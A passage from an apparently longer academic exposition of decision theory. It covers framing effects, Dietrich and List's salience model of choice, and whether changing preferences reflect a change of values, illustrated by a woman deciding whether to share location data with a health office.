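Bermúdez thinks that people always rank outcomes under some description, and that this series therefore contains three objects of preference and does not form a circle. If the first and last items were a single object, Agamemnon would prefer it to itself. Bermúdez calls preferences like Agamemnon's *quasi-cyclical*.

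Bermúdez argues that preferences that depend on how an outcome is described can be rational, because people prefer things for reasons and can see some of those reasons only under certain descriptions. Someone facing a complicated decision should take account of all the reasons, and so must consider the outcome under more than one description. This may leave them with preferences like Agamemnon's, which Bermúdez thinks are rational because the process that led to them was rational.

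In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau accepts all three statements but denies that the first two compare specific outcomes. They hold only when other things are equal, like Sven Ove Hansson's preference for a round table. Other things are not equal here because the murder would also satisfy Artemis, so Agamemnon may consistently conclude, whatever he calls the act, that on balance he should go ahead.

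One can also object to the claim that Agamemnon ranks outcomes only under descriptions. He knows that he cannot obey Artemis without killing Iphigenia, so if he thinks of the sacrifice only as obedience when he decides, he is ignoring something he knows and cares about. And if a description is part of what an agent chooses, description invariance still holds, because the agent is then choosing between different things. Lau gives the example of a project that will succeed only if a person approaches it with the right mindset. That person should evaluate the project and the mindset together.

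Bermúdez also applies his view to self-control. A woman may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefer "having successfully resisted the drink" to the drink. Thinking of the clear head this way lets her act on a preference she really has. Redescription can help people to wait. In a 1975 experiment that Bermúdez cites, children who thought of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" waited 13 minutes on average, while those who thought of them as "yummy and chewy" waited 5. But as Lau replies, if resisting temptation is valuable, it was part of the outcome from the start, and the woman undervalued the outcome when she left it out. The new description corrects that omission, and she then needs only one ranking.

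Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, are more sympathetic to Bermúdez, but they would base his conclusion on different grounds. They separate a *descriptive frame*, the words in which someone presents a choice, from a *conceptual frame*, the agent's own way of thinking about it. Description invariance concerns only descriptive frames, and nobody has described Agamemnon's choice to him in two different ways. He has two ways of evaluating it, as a father and as a commander, which rank the options in opposite orders. If he accepts both and has no principle for settling conflicts between them, his overall ranking is *incomplete*, meaning that neither option ranks above the other and they are not tied either.

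This seems the best account of the case. It keeps Bermúdez's plausible claim that Agamemnon has to look at the sacrifice in both ways to understand his decision, without requiring him to prefer an outcome under one name and disprefer it under another. However, it does not settle what he should do. Sher and McKenzie admit that the leading formal theories offer no guidance on how to reconcile such values, because those theories assume that the agent has already reconciled them.

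### Choice with frames

In *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), the economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein model framing by replacing the ordinary choice function with one that has two inputs. The option the agent picks from the menu A under the frame f is written c(A, f). A frame is any observable feature of the situation that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. An observer must therefore decide what is irrelevant before using the model. If the woman learned something from the phrase "location tracking", the phrase was not a frame in this sense.

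Suppose that she learned nothing from it, and that she ranks three options as follows.

| Frame | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warning your contacts" | share | questionnaire | withhold |
| "Location tracking" | questionnaire | withhold | share |

If all three options are available, she shares under the first frame, fills in the questionnaire under the second, and never withholds. Salant and Rubinstein identify conditions under which the options an agent picks under at least one frame are exactly those that no other available option beats in a single transitive, possibly incomplete ranking.

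Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use choices of this kind to judge what is better for the agent. They count x as better than y only if the agent never picks y when x is available, whatever the frame. In symbols,

x P* y if and only if c(A, f) ≠ y for every frame f and every menu A that contains both x and y.

The woman never withholds when she could fill in the questionnaire, so filling it in is better for her than withholding. Sharing is neither better nor worse than either of these options, because she favours it in one frame but not in the other.

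The relation P* can never contain a cycle. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, the agent could not pick anything from {x, y, z}, since the menu would contain a better option than each one. This holds even if the agent chooses erratically within each frame, so Bernheim and Rangel get a consistent standard without assuming that the agent's choices are consistent.

The drawback of P* is that it may settle few comparisons. In the example it settles only one of three, and it leaves open whether the woman should share her data, which is what the office wants to know. Considering more frames can remove comparisons but not add any. If a third phrase, perhaps "government survey", would lead her to withhold rather than fill in the questionnaire, P* would settle none of the three. For anyone who switches in the disease problem, P* ranks neither programme above the other.

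Bernheim and Rangel reply that an observer may discard some choices if there is independent evidence that the agent misunderstood its options. This restores some comparisons, but which ones depends on the evidence used. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying choices that people could improve on. The first looks for specific misconceptions, the second measures how confident people are, and the third checks whether they show the same pattern in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. In experiments on risky choice, the methods singled out different choices and had conflicting implications about which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

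A missing comparison in P* also does not show what the agent's values are like. The woman may have no overall preference between sharing and withholding, or she may firmly prefer one but overlook that preference when she hears a particular phrase.

### When the agent knows that the descriptions are equivalent

Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who see both versions of the disease problem want to answer them consistently, even though each original answer remains tempting, as an optical illusion persists after someone has explained it. The evidence McKenzie and colleagues collected is less clear. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch (1993), only 69 and 47 per cent of the people who had switched answers in the disease problem said afterwards that they should treat the versions alike. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate how fatty ground beef was, and 45 per cent gave different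 ratings to beef that was "85% lean" and beef that was "15% fat". When participants saw the two descriptions side by side and learned that only the wording differed, just 15 per cent of the whole group changed their ratings.

Those who kept different ratings for the beef may have been right to do so. They were comparing it with other beef on the market, and a speaker who mentions fat may think this beef is fattier than most. The wording is still evidence of that to someone who knows that 85 per cent lean means 15 per cent fat. An agent can therefore rationally rank things differently depending on the wording, even when it knows that two descriptions are logically equivalent. It should stop doing so when it knows what is typical, or knows that the speaker chose the words at random.

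If a switch rested on a misunderstanding, such as reading "200" as "at least 200", it is no longer justified once the agent understands both descriptions. A shift in the reference point may still influence the agent, but it gives no reason to choose differently, and following it can leave the agent worse off. In another problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, 150 people made two decisions together. Of these, 73 per cent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and also preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better whichever outcome occurs. All 86 people who saw the combined options chose the better pair.

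The money problem has a right answer that people can see once someone combines the options, but the disease problem may not have one. Tversky and Kahneman admit that comparing the two versions of the disease problem does not show which preference to give up, and for some people both choices may be permissible.

A person's values can leave two options unranked, as in an example that McKenzie and colleagues use for incomplete preferences, adapted here to health and privacy. Suppose the woman thinks a unit of health is worth between two and three units of privacy, and has no more precise view. An option with 5 units of each is better than one with 4 of health and 6 of privacy at any weight in that range. Whether it is also better than one with 4 of health and 7.5 of privacy depends on the weight. If health counts double, the totals are 15 and 15.5, and if it counts triple, they are 20 and 19.5.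 Her values therefore don't determine which is better, and they still wouldn't if the second option had another tenth of a unit of privacy, though that would be enough to break an exact tie.

If she chooses the first option under one phrase and the second under another, neither choice goes against her values, even if she knows that the phrases are equivalent. She is using the phrase to choose, as she might use a coin toss. She has to be careful about combining such choices, since two that are harmless separately can together leave her worse off, as they did in the money problem.

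Agamemnon can also know that different descriptions fit the same act and still see different reasons under each. If he has an overall preference, it should take account of the reasons on both sides. If he has none, he is in the same position as the woman with imprecise weights.

Whether or not her switch was reasonable, a framing effect can reverse her choice whenever someone changes the wording. To test for one, an observer could ask her today using the pandemic phrase. If she agrees, the wording is enough to explain why she refused, without supposing that her values changed. If she now refuses under both phrases but would have agreed under both during the pandemic, something other than the wording reversed her choice.

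## A model of which considerations an agent attends to in each context

Officials might have used the same words both times, and the woman might have refused in the flu season because she thought about her privacy, which she had not considered during the pandemic. To describe such a case, a theory has to distinguish how an agent ranks considerations from which ones it takes into account when choosing. Dietrich and List do this by treating options as bundles of properties. A shopper might consider whether a yoghurt is low-fat and whether it tastes of fruit, but not whether its label has an even number of letters. In their theory, the context determines which properties the agent considers, and a single ranking of bundles of properties determines what it chooses.

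### Properties and salience

In Sen's example, a polite guest cares whether a piece of cake is the largest on offer, which depends on the other pieces. Dietrich and List therefore assign properties to pairs (x, K) of an option x and a context K, rather than to options alone. They distinguish three kinds of properties.

- An *option property* depends only on the option. If x has it in one context, x has it in every context. Being low-fat is an example.
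- A *context property* depends only on the context. In any given context, either every option has it or none does. One example is that music is playing.
- A *relational property* depends on both, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf.

An observer starts with a list of properties that might matter to the agent. Let P(x, K) be the set of listed properties that x has in K. The observer then attributes two things to the agent. The *salience function* M gives the set M(K) of *motivationally salient* properties in each context K, which are the ones the agent takes into account there. The *fundamental preference relation* ≥ ranks bundles of properties and is the same in every context. The agent perceives x in K as the bundle

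x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

which contains the properties that x has in K and that the agent considers in K. It chooses

C(K) = {x in K : x_K ≥ y_K for every y in K}.

This is the usual rule of picking whatever ranks highest on the menu, except that the agent ranks the options as it perceives them.

M may differ between two contexts only if they differ in some listed context property. So an observer who supposes that the woman considered her privacy in one year but not the other must name something about the situation, such as the pandemic, that could explain the difference.

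### Four guests and a fruit basket

Dietrich and List apply the theory to four dinner guests who each choose a fruit from a basket. The properties are big, medium, small, polite and chocolate-offering. Polite is a relational property, which holds if the fruit taken is not the last of its kind in the basket. Chocolate-offering is a context property, which holds if the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit.

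Bonnie always takes one of the largest fruits. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of any kind, and considers size only after that. Coco takes anything, unless the smell of chocolate makes him hungry, in which case he takes one of the largest. William chooses as Pauline does unless he smells chocolate, in which case he chooses as Bonnie does.

| Guest | Salient without chocolate | Salient with chocolate | Ranking of bundles |
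|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | sizes | sizes | {big} > {medium} > {small} |
| Pauline | sizes, polite | sizes, polite | {big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small} |
| Coco | nothing | sizes | same as Bonnie's |
| William | sizes, polite | sizes | same as Pauline's |

Suppose the basket holds two small apples and one big banana. Bonnie perceives each apple as {small} and the banana as {big}, so she takes the banana. Pauline perceives each apple as {small, polite} and the banana, which is the last of its kind, as {big}. She takes an apple, and so does William. Coco perceives every fruit as the empty bundle, so he does not mind which he gets.

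The host now adds a small chocolate-covered pear. Bonnie still takes the banana and Pauline still takes an apple. Coco begins to notice sizes and takes the banana. William stops considering politeness, perceives the apples and the pear as {small} and the banana as {big}, and takes the banana too.

Pauline's ranking contains Bonnie's, so all four guests could have the same fundamental relation and differ only in what they consider.

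### Context-variance and context-relatedness

If the host adds a second big banana instead of the pear, Pauline also switches from an apple to a banana, because she now perceives each banana as {big, polite}. She considers the same properties as before, but the banana has gained one of them, whereas William switched because he stopped considering a property.

Dietrich and List call an agent's motivation *context-variant* if M differs between contexts, as with William and Coco. They call it *context-related* if the salient properties in at least one context include a relational or context property, as with William and Pauline. Bonnie's motivation is neither. Like the agent of classical theory, she has one ranking of the fruits themselves.

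They suggest that context-variance often marks bounded rationality, including framing effects, and that context-relatedness often marks a more sophisticated rationality. One of their sophisticated agents is a professor who considers procedure in both contexts, voting for a university reform if the dean and president followed the proper procedures and against the same reform if they did not.

Dietrich and List add that neither link always holds. For example, they count a shopper who picks any banana of above-average size as boundedly rational, although being above average is a relational property. An exception in the other direction is a driver who stops noticing the scenery when a child runs into the road. Her motivation is context-variant, and nobody would want it to stay constant.

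Some choices fit either description. Suppose someone always picks the option most similar to the status quo. She may care about similarity to the status quo as such, which is the same relational property in every context. Or she may compare each option with whatever she currently has. She then considers similarity to one particular thing in one context and to another thing in the next, and each of these is an option property. Dietrich and List leave the question of which is true of her to psychology.

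### Which choices fit the theory

An observer can test whether choices fit the theory without knowing M or the fundamental relation, using three conditions that Dietrich and List state relative to the list of properties.

1. If two options in a context have the same properties, the agent chooses both or neither.
2. If two contexts offer the same bundles of properties, the agent chooses the same bundles in both.
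3. If a bundle is available in a context, and for each bundle available there the agent has somewhere chosen the first when the other was available, then it chooses the first bundle in this context.

They prove that some M and some fundamental relation explain an agent's choices if and only if the choices satisfy conditions 1 and 3. Condition 2 follows from condition 3.

A guest who always takes the left-hand one of two identical apples violates condition 1. A guest violates condition 3 if he takes the big fruit from a basket with one big, one medium and one small fruit, all of different kinds, but takes the medium one when the small one is missing. The observer could make both guests' choices satisfy the conditions by adding "is on the left" and "comes from a basket of three" to the list of properties. If the list has a separate property for every pair of option and context, any choices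 satisfy the conditions, just as any choices fit a single ranking if each option's description includes its menu.

Even a short list can leave an agent a lot of freedom in what to choose. The bundles in conditions 2 and 3 include context properties, so the same bundle is never available in two contexts that differ in a listed context property. Under these conditions, an agent's choices in one such context therefore do not limit her choices in the other. If "there is a pandemic" is on the list, the woman's choices during the pandemic do not limit what she may choose in a flu season.

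### Several explanations of the same choices

Another possible explanation of Coco's choices is that he always considers both size and whether the basket offers chocolate. He ranks bundles by size if they include "chocolate-offering" and ranks them equally if they do not. His motivation would then be constant but context-related.

Dietrich and List prove that every explanation with a varying M has an equivalent with a constant M. Their construction makes every listed property salient in every context. Each bundle then includes the properties of its context, so the new relation can rank the bundles from each context exactly as the old relation ranked the bundles of properties the agent noticed there.

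The woman's case shows what this means. Let the list be "protects health", which sharing does, "private", which withholding is, and "pandemic". Suppose that only health was salient in the pandemic, that health and privacy are both salient in the flu season, and that her fundamental relation is

{private} > {protects health} > ∅,

where ∅ is the empty bundle. In the pandemic she perceived sharing as {protects health} and withholding as ∅, so she shared. In the flu season she compares {protects health} with {private} and refuses. On this account she ranked privacy above health all along, even while she was sharing her data.

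In the equivalent account with a constant M, all three properties are always salient, but privacy adds nothing to a bundle that includes "pandemic". On this account, she noticed her privacy during the pandemic but gave it no weight, and we could not tell from any of her choices whether she did this or overlooked it.

Her choices could distinguish both accounts from a third, on which she gave privacy some weight in the pandemic but less than health. An observer could have offered her two apps that protected health equally well, only one of which kept her movements private. She would have been indifferent if she had overlooked privacy or given it no weight, and would otherwise have picked the private app. But the offer might have reminded her of privacy, and so changed whether she considered it.

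Dietrich and List propose three kinds of criteria for choosing among explanations that fit equally well. The first is to count a property as salient only where it affects what the agent chooses. Their test compares only contexts with the same context properties, since someone who picks moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day may still care about ultraviolet light on a sunny one. Without chocolate, size makes no difference to what Coco chooses, so the test favours the explanation that he does not consider it. But this result is partly built into the test, which can never count a context property as salient because such properties are the same in all the contexts it compares. For the same reason, the test would favour the explanation that the woman overlooked her privacy, whether or not she did.

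Another criterion uses evidence other than choices, such as what people say or how their brains respond. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know more about what they considered than about what made them consider it. The woman could probably tell an interviewer that she had not thought about her privacy, but she might be wrong about why.

The last criterion is parsimony. An observer should prefer an M that makes few properties salient and varies little across contexts, but these aims can conflict. Coco has at most three salient properties in any context if M varies, and four if M is constant.

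Parsimony also helps with prediction. Suppose an observer has only seen Bonnie choose in silence, and the host puts on music. If only sizes are salient to her, the observer can predict that she will take the largest fruit. If whether music is playing is salient too, then "big, with music" is a new bundle, and nobody has seen where she ranks it. The more parsimonious model's prediction is correct only if music does not affect what she considers, and the observer cannot establish that from her choices in silence.

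### What makes a property salient

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that their theory does not explain what it means for a context to select a property. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. If the colour of the cup were the only selected property, the theory would still predict your preference correctly, even though the colour is not your reason for preferring coffee.

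Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference. But then they could not use selected properties to explain what reasons are. It would also be unclear what attention has to do with selection, and they need attention to explain framing effects.

The difference-making test gives the best reply to the example of the cups. If the cups are swapped, so that the coffee is in blue cups and the tea in red ones, and you still take the coffee, the colour was not salient. The test is not circular, because it does not mention reasons. But it requires that someone can swap the cups, and Dietrich and List define it formally only for sets of contexts that allow enough comparisons of this kind.

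*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2012) treats salience as a basic notion and leaves it to psychology to determine which properties are salient. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List 2013) mentions three possible accounts. A consideration might motivate an agent once the agent has the concept of it, understands what it is like (as a policy maker may fail to understand what war involves), or focuses on it. If salience is attention, there is evidence for it besides choices, so the claim that attention affects choice can be tested empirically. But the difference-making test does not measure attention, since it can show that privacy made no difference to the woman in the pandemic without showing that she failed to notice it.

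Schwarz also distinguishes salient properties from many of the reasons people usually give. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but you care about staying dry, as does the man with the raincoat. An observer who listed "useful in the rain" as a property might mistake a new belief about the weather for a change in M.

### Fixed preferences or varying preferences

The fundamental relation is the same in every context, yet the woman preferred sharing in the pandemic and prefers withholding now. Dietrich and List point out that the theory allows both descriptions. For each context K, they define a ranking ≿_K of the options themselves:

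x ≿_K y if and only if x_K ≥ y_K.

On the left, the ranking varies with the context while the options stay the same. On the right, the ranking is fixed and the options vary, because the agent perceives them differently in each context. Both sides describe the same choice function, with the same M and the same fundamental relation. In Coco's case, by contrast, two different explanations fitted his choices.

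An example from *Where do preferences come from?* shows how one relation yields several rankings. Someone ranks bundles of properties of cakes as follows:

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > ∅.

If she considers only sweetness, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that is not sweet. If she considers only health, or both properties, she prefers the healthy one. An observer can report that her preference between the two cakes changed, or that she always preferred {healthy} to {sweet} and to ∅ but did not always notice that one of the cakes was healthy.

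Dietrich and List develop the second description by giving the agent its own set of options, separate from the observer's. A perception function maps each of the observer's options to one of the agent's. For example, someone may perceive a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink and be indifferent between them. If she learns to tell them apart, she may come to prefer one, although her ranking of drinks as she perceives them has not changed.

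This description should appeal to economists who want to keep the assumption of stable preferences. An observer does not know in advance how the agent perceives its options, and so needs a way to say what was on the menu that does not depend on those perceptions. This is a reason not to define options as perceived bundles from the start, even though doing so might seem simpler and would return us to the classical theory. Another reason is that, in a plain sense, the health office asked the woman for the same data both times, however she thought of it.

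Dietrich and List say that the choice between the readings depends partly on the observer. They add that the readings give different psychological accounts of the agent, so psychology may have to decide between them. It is not obvious how it could, because evidence that the woman overlooked her privacy is evidence about M, which both readings share.

The readings would differ in substance if the fundamental relation were a state of mind in its own right. Dietrich and List offer two interpretations of it, either as judgements about which combinations of considerations are better or only as dispositions to prefer some combinations to others when the agent considers them. Suppose the woman, if asked during the pandemic, would have said that her privacy mattered more to her than the possible benefits of her data for public health. Then she had a standing judgement that she failed to apply, and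 it would be natural to say that her preferences were fixed. If she had only a disposition, calling her preferences fixed just summarises how her varying preferences fit together.

That summary can still be false, since an observer who knows what the agent considers can find that no fixed relation fits its rankings. Dietrich and List show that, given some assumptions about which motivational states are possible, a single relation generates the agent's rankings across all of them if two conditions hold. First, the agent is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, if more properties become salient but neither of two options has any of the newly salient ones, the agent ranks those two options as before.

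One of Dietrich and List's examples seems to breach the second condition. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then starts to consider whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which puts him in a more refined frame of mind, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that another property, the sophistication of the food, must have become salient too. They may be right, but without independent evidence of what the man considered, an observer could give the same reply to any counterexample.

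A fixed relation does not have to be rational either. In another of their examples, a buyer compares three cars, each of which has two of three attractive properties. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and green, and the Hybrid is big and green. When he compares two cars, he considers only the properties in which they differ. He picks the Beetle over the Hybrid because he ranks {fast} above {big}, the Hybrid over the Hummer because he ranks {green} above {fast}, and the Hummer over the Beetle because he ranks {big} above {green}. His relation is therefore cyclic, although it never changes.

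### Salience and information

A defender of stable preferences might go further and say that the woman merely learned something. Someone who notices that a cake is healthy seems to have gained information, and classical theory can explain preferences that change with information. Dietrich and List think some cases fit this account but many do not.

In the standard theory of learning, an agent must already have given some probability to whatever it learns, so it cannot have been unaware of the possibility. Learning also rules out possibilities permanently, so it is hard to use it to explain an agent who switches back and forth. William forgets his manners whenever there is chocolate and remembers them when it is gone, without learning anything about manners.

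Their other example is a man fighting alcohol addiction, who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. He already knows what wine is like, so he does not expect to learn anything in the bar that would justify a drink. These arguments are convincing about William and the drinker but weaker for the woman, because she had new information both when the pandemic began and when it ended.

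### Whether a change in salience is a change of values

A change of values is a change in a fundamental preference, not a derived one. The woman's preference for sharing is hard to classify as either, because it came from her ranking of bundles together with what she noticed, and noticing is not a belief. But it depended on another preference, so it seems closer to derived than fundamental. If she overlooked her privacy during the pandemic and remembered it afterwards, her values did not change.

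A change in M can be a change of values. Pauline cares about manners and Bonnie does not, but they could have the same fundamental relation, since Bonnie's choices never depend on where she ranks polite bundles. If Bonnie became like Pauline, most people would say her values had changed, and the theory could represent this as a change in M alone.

*Where do preferences come from?* illustrates the same difficulty with a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player ranks bundles of payoffs by their sum. If only his own payoff is salient, he compares 2 with 3 if the other player cooperates, and 0 with 1 if the other defects, so he defects either way. If both payoffs are salient, he compares 4 with 3 and 3 with 2, so he cooperates. A selfish player can therefore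 become unselfish without changing how he ranks bundles.

A property can fail to be salient because the agent does not notice it, or because the agent notices it and does not care. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, William forgets about politeness when he smells chocolate. In another, from *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), a wine drinker may always have known something about a wine's acidity without being moved by it, and Dietrich and List count it as a genuine change of preference when such a dimension becomes salient. William's values stay the same when he starts noticing politeness again, but a drinker who starts to care about acidity for its own sake has acquired a new fundamental preference, even if the formal relation is the same.

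An agent may also leave a consideration out on purpose. Dietrich and List allow that people can ask themselves which considerations are good reasons and so influence which ones motivate them. Suppose the woman had decided during the pandemic that privacy should not count in an emergency. M would be the same as if she had overlooked privacy, but she would have left it out because of her view about what matters. Her values may have changed if she has since given up that view, but they have not if she still holds it and the emergency is over.

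A constant fundamental relation in the model is therefore weak evidence that an agent's values are constant. Dietrich and List allow the time to be a context property. An observer could include "it is after the pandemic" as a property and then fit a constant relation to the woman's choices, even if living through the pandemic had made her care far more about privacy.

Her response to a reminder would have been better evidence. Suppose someone had told her during the pandemic that the office would be able to see everywhere she went. If she had said she had not thought of that, and had then refused, her later refusal would not require a change in her values. If she had said she knew and did not mind, inattention could not explain why she minds now.

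## When a different ranking is a change of values

Suppose the woman knew during the pandemic that the health office could see everywhere she went, and did not mind. In the flu season she does mind, although the office asks for the same data in the same words and offers no alternative. A change of values would explain this, but so might something she learned in the meantime. Some economists assume that tastes do not change, so they would look for something she had learned even if nothing were obvious.

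### Information that changes values

An agent's values change when a fundamental preference changes. Learning which lottery ticket will win changes only a derived preference, but information can also change a fundamental one. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who loses his liking for social events after learning that someone he loved has died. His preference for company over solitude did not depend on believing that this person was alive, so the news caused him to lose the preference without justifying the loss.

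The same event can change one person's preferences and not another's. In another of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, both prefer medicine to physics, and both have a patient die early in their course. Doyle switches to physics, but Paris stays. Both already knew that patients die, so new information does not seem to explain the difference. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that it depends on how committed each student was to medicine.

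Imagine that the health office had sent the woman a printout of everywhere she went during the pandemic. She might have realised from it that strangers could tell when she saw her doctor, which she had always wanted to keep private. In that case her new preference for withholding the data is derived. Or the printout might have left her with a dislike of being watched, even by people who could learn nothing of interest, and then her values changed. An observer could try to find out which by convincing her that the printout was a hoax and that the office kept no such records. A derived preference should disappear along with the belief behind it, but a new dislike would probably remain. (The test is not conclusive, because sheer relief might cure the dislike as well.)

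A preference can also be both fundamental and derived. A citizen may prefer democracy to authoritarian rule both for its own sake and because he thinks democracy is better at fighting corruption. If he stops believing that, he will still prefer democracy for its own sake. Many people value privacy in both ways, so a person who gives a practical reason for guarding her data may also value privacy for its own sake.

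### Whether any preference is fundamental

The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that any preference is independent of belief. Strohmaier and Messerli report that he is arguing against the economist Ken Binmore, who calls a preference *intrinsic* if nothing the agent could learn would change it. Bradley points out that we want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy in many circumstances, but not if others would envy us enough to kill us. Even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on what we believe about the two flavors.

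Strohmaier and Messerli can accept all this because they do not require a fundamental preference to survive new information. The outgoing person's liking for company was fundamental until the letter arrived. But Bradley's examples also suggest a more radical view, that every preference rests on further preferences and beliefs. Then anyone who kept giving reasons for a preference would either go on forever or end up repeating himself. Strohmaier and Messerli reject the first because a mind can store only finitely many preferences, and the second because it would be circular. Someone who prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because he prefers thought to money cannot then justify preferring thought to money by citing his preference for philosophy.

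They add that people do run out of reasons, especially in matters of taste. Someone may simply prefer the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Her preference may come from having enjoyed a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* as a child, but that memory would explain the preference without justifying it.

The argument against circles is the less convincing of the two, since a person's preferences might support one another without any of them being the foundation. Even then, we could still ask whether an agent's values had changed, by asking whether a new belief or a new desire had shifted its whole network of attitudes. Strohmaier and Messerli say that they could restate much of their account in those terms.

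### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They think nobody disputes about tastes for the same reason that nobody disputes about the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. In their view, when behaviour changes, an economist should keep looking for changes in prices and incomes instead of attributing it to a change in taste.

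To do this, they distinguish between the goods that people buy and the *commodities* that people want those goods for. A household produces commodities out of goods, time and skill. Each commodity has a *shadow price*, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour of listening gives her more appreciation. This lowers the shadow price of appreciation, and she consumes more of it. Her utility function has not changed, although she seems to have acquired a taste for music.

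With heroin, practice has the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and past use makes it more expensive to produce. Suppose a dose costs 1 and at first yields one unit of euphoria, and a user takes 10 doses. Later a dose yields only a quarter of a unit, which raises the shadow price of euphoria from 1 to 4. If her demand is inelastic, so that she spends more on euphoria when its price rises, she might now want 5 units, which take 20 doses. She then uses twice as much heroin to get half as much euphoria, with the same tastes as before. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, the reverse of what people commonly suppose.

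The commodity behind fashion is *social distinction*, which people gain by adopting early what others will later approve. A jacket with shoulder pads provided distinction in the 1980s but stopped doing so once the style was old. People who gave up such jackets may have wanted distinction just as much as before. This account predicts fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, which nobody sees. It also predicts that people in rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same. One person's distinction comes largely at the expense of another's, so when everyone's income rises, each person has to spend more just to keep up.

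Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they want readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. They also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

They would probably explain the woman's refusal by a change in the number of infections her data could prevent. If that number had not changed, they could suppose that sharing now reduces her privacy more than before, perhaps because the office already knows so much about her that each new record reveals a great deal.

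### What it costs to keep tastes stable

That last supposition might be true, but its only support so far is that it would keep her tastes constant. Stigler and Becker complain that economists use changing tastes as "a convenient crutch" when their analysis fails. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, replies that the same objection applies to their own method. The changes in belief that economists must assume to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and the evidence may constrain them no better. In the heroin example, nobody can observe a stock of "euphoric capital", and the explanation works only if the demand for euphoria is inelastic enough.

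There may also be direct evidence that tastes change. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, so if preferences are states of that system, the drug probably changes some fundamental preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli expect ordinary events such as growing up and pregnancy to do the same. Their argument requires the mentalist reading of preferences and does not identify which preferences changed, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think that none did.

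Dietrich and List object that an agent with stable tastes would have to be implausibly complicated. They imagine a capitalist businessman who decides to devote his life to charity after surviving a plane crash, and a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour. In the standard theory, an agent can learn only what it already gave some probability, so these men must have had beliefs and preferences about every possible lesson beforehand. Suppose an economist can explain the businessman's conversion by adding ten yes-or-no questions to his picture of the world, such as whether helping strangers is satisfying after a narrow escape. The businessman must then have had beliefs and preferences about 1,024 times as many possibilities, most of which had never occurred to him.

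Stigler and Becker could answer that they only want to predict behaviour and do not mind how many beliefs a model attributes to people. That is reasonable for forecasting heroin sales, but a model could predict every donation the businessman makes and still be wrong about whether his values changed.

Their thesis is more persuasive as advice than as a claim about people's minds. Strohmaier and Messerli reject it, but they warn that it is too easy to explain every puzzle by inventing a change of taste. Someone who did so might never notice the part that distinction plays in fashion.

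### Fixed conditional desirabilities

Bradley compares three models of changing preferences by what they hold fixed. In *classical conditioning*, an agent's preferences change only because it receives information, while its fundamental beliefs and desires stay the same. In *Jeffrey conditioning*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, its prior beliefs can change too. In *generalised conditioning*, its fundamental desires can also change.

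Generalised conditioning uses Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the agent assigns a probability P and a *desirability* V to propositions, including propositions about what it will do. The desirability of a proposition is how welcome the news would be that it is true, so anything the agent is already certain of has a desirability of 0. The *conditional desirability* of β given α is how welcome β would be on top of α:

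V(β | α) = V(β and α) − V(α).

Let α₁, α₂ and so on be propositions of which exactly one is true, and suppose that the agent changes its mind about them. Its new probabilities Q and desirabilities W for any other proposition β are

Q(β) = Σ P(β | αᵢ) Q(αᵢ),

W(β) = Σ [V(β | αᵢ) + W(αᵢ)] Q(αᵢ | β),

where the sums run over all the αᵢ. The terms P(β | αᵢ) and V(β | αᵢ) are the old ones. The agent's attitudes *given* each αᵢ therefore stay fixed, and everything else follows from its new attitudes to the αᵢ themselves.

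The earlier case in which only the woman's belief in a pandemic changed fits this pattern. Here α₁ is that there is a pandemic, and α₂ is that there is not. The desirability of sharing given each of them stays the same, and her ranking reverses because the probabilities she assigns to them change.

The same equations can describe a change that starts with a desire. Now let α₁ be that her movements become known and α₂ that they stay private. She gives each a probability of 1/2 and is as likely to share as to withhold. She thinks her movements will become known with probability 0.8 if she shares her data and 0.2 if she withholds it, since they could become known in other ways. These beliefs stay the same throughout.

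| Desirability of | Movements known | Movements private |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing, given this | 2 | 8 |
| Withholding, given this | −8 | −2 |
| This itself, in the pandemic | −2 | 2 |
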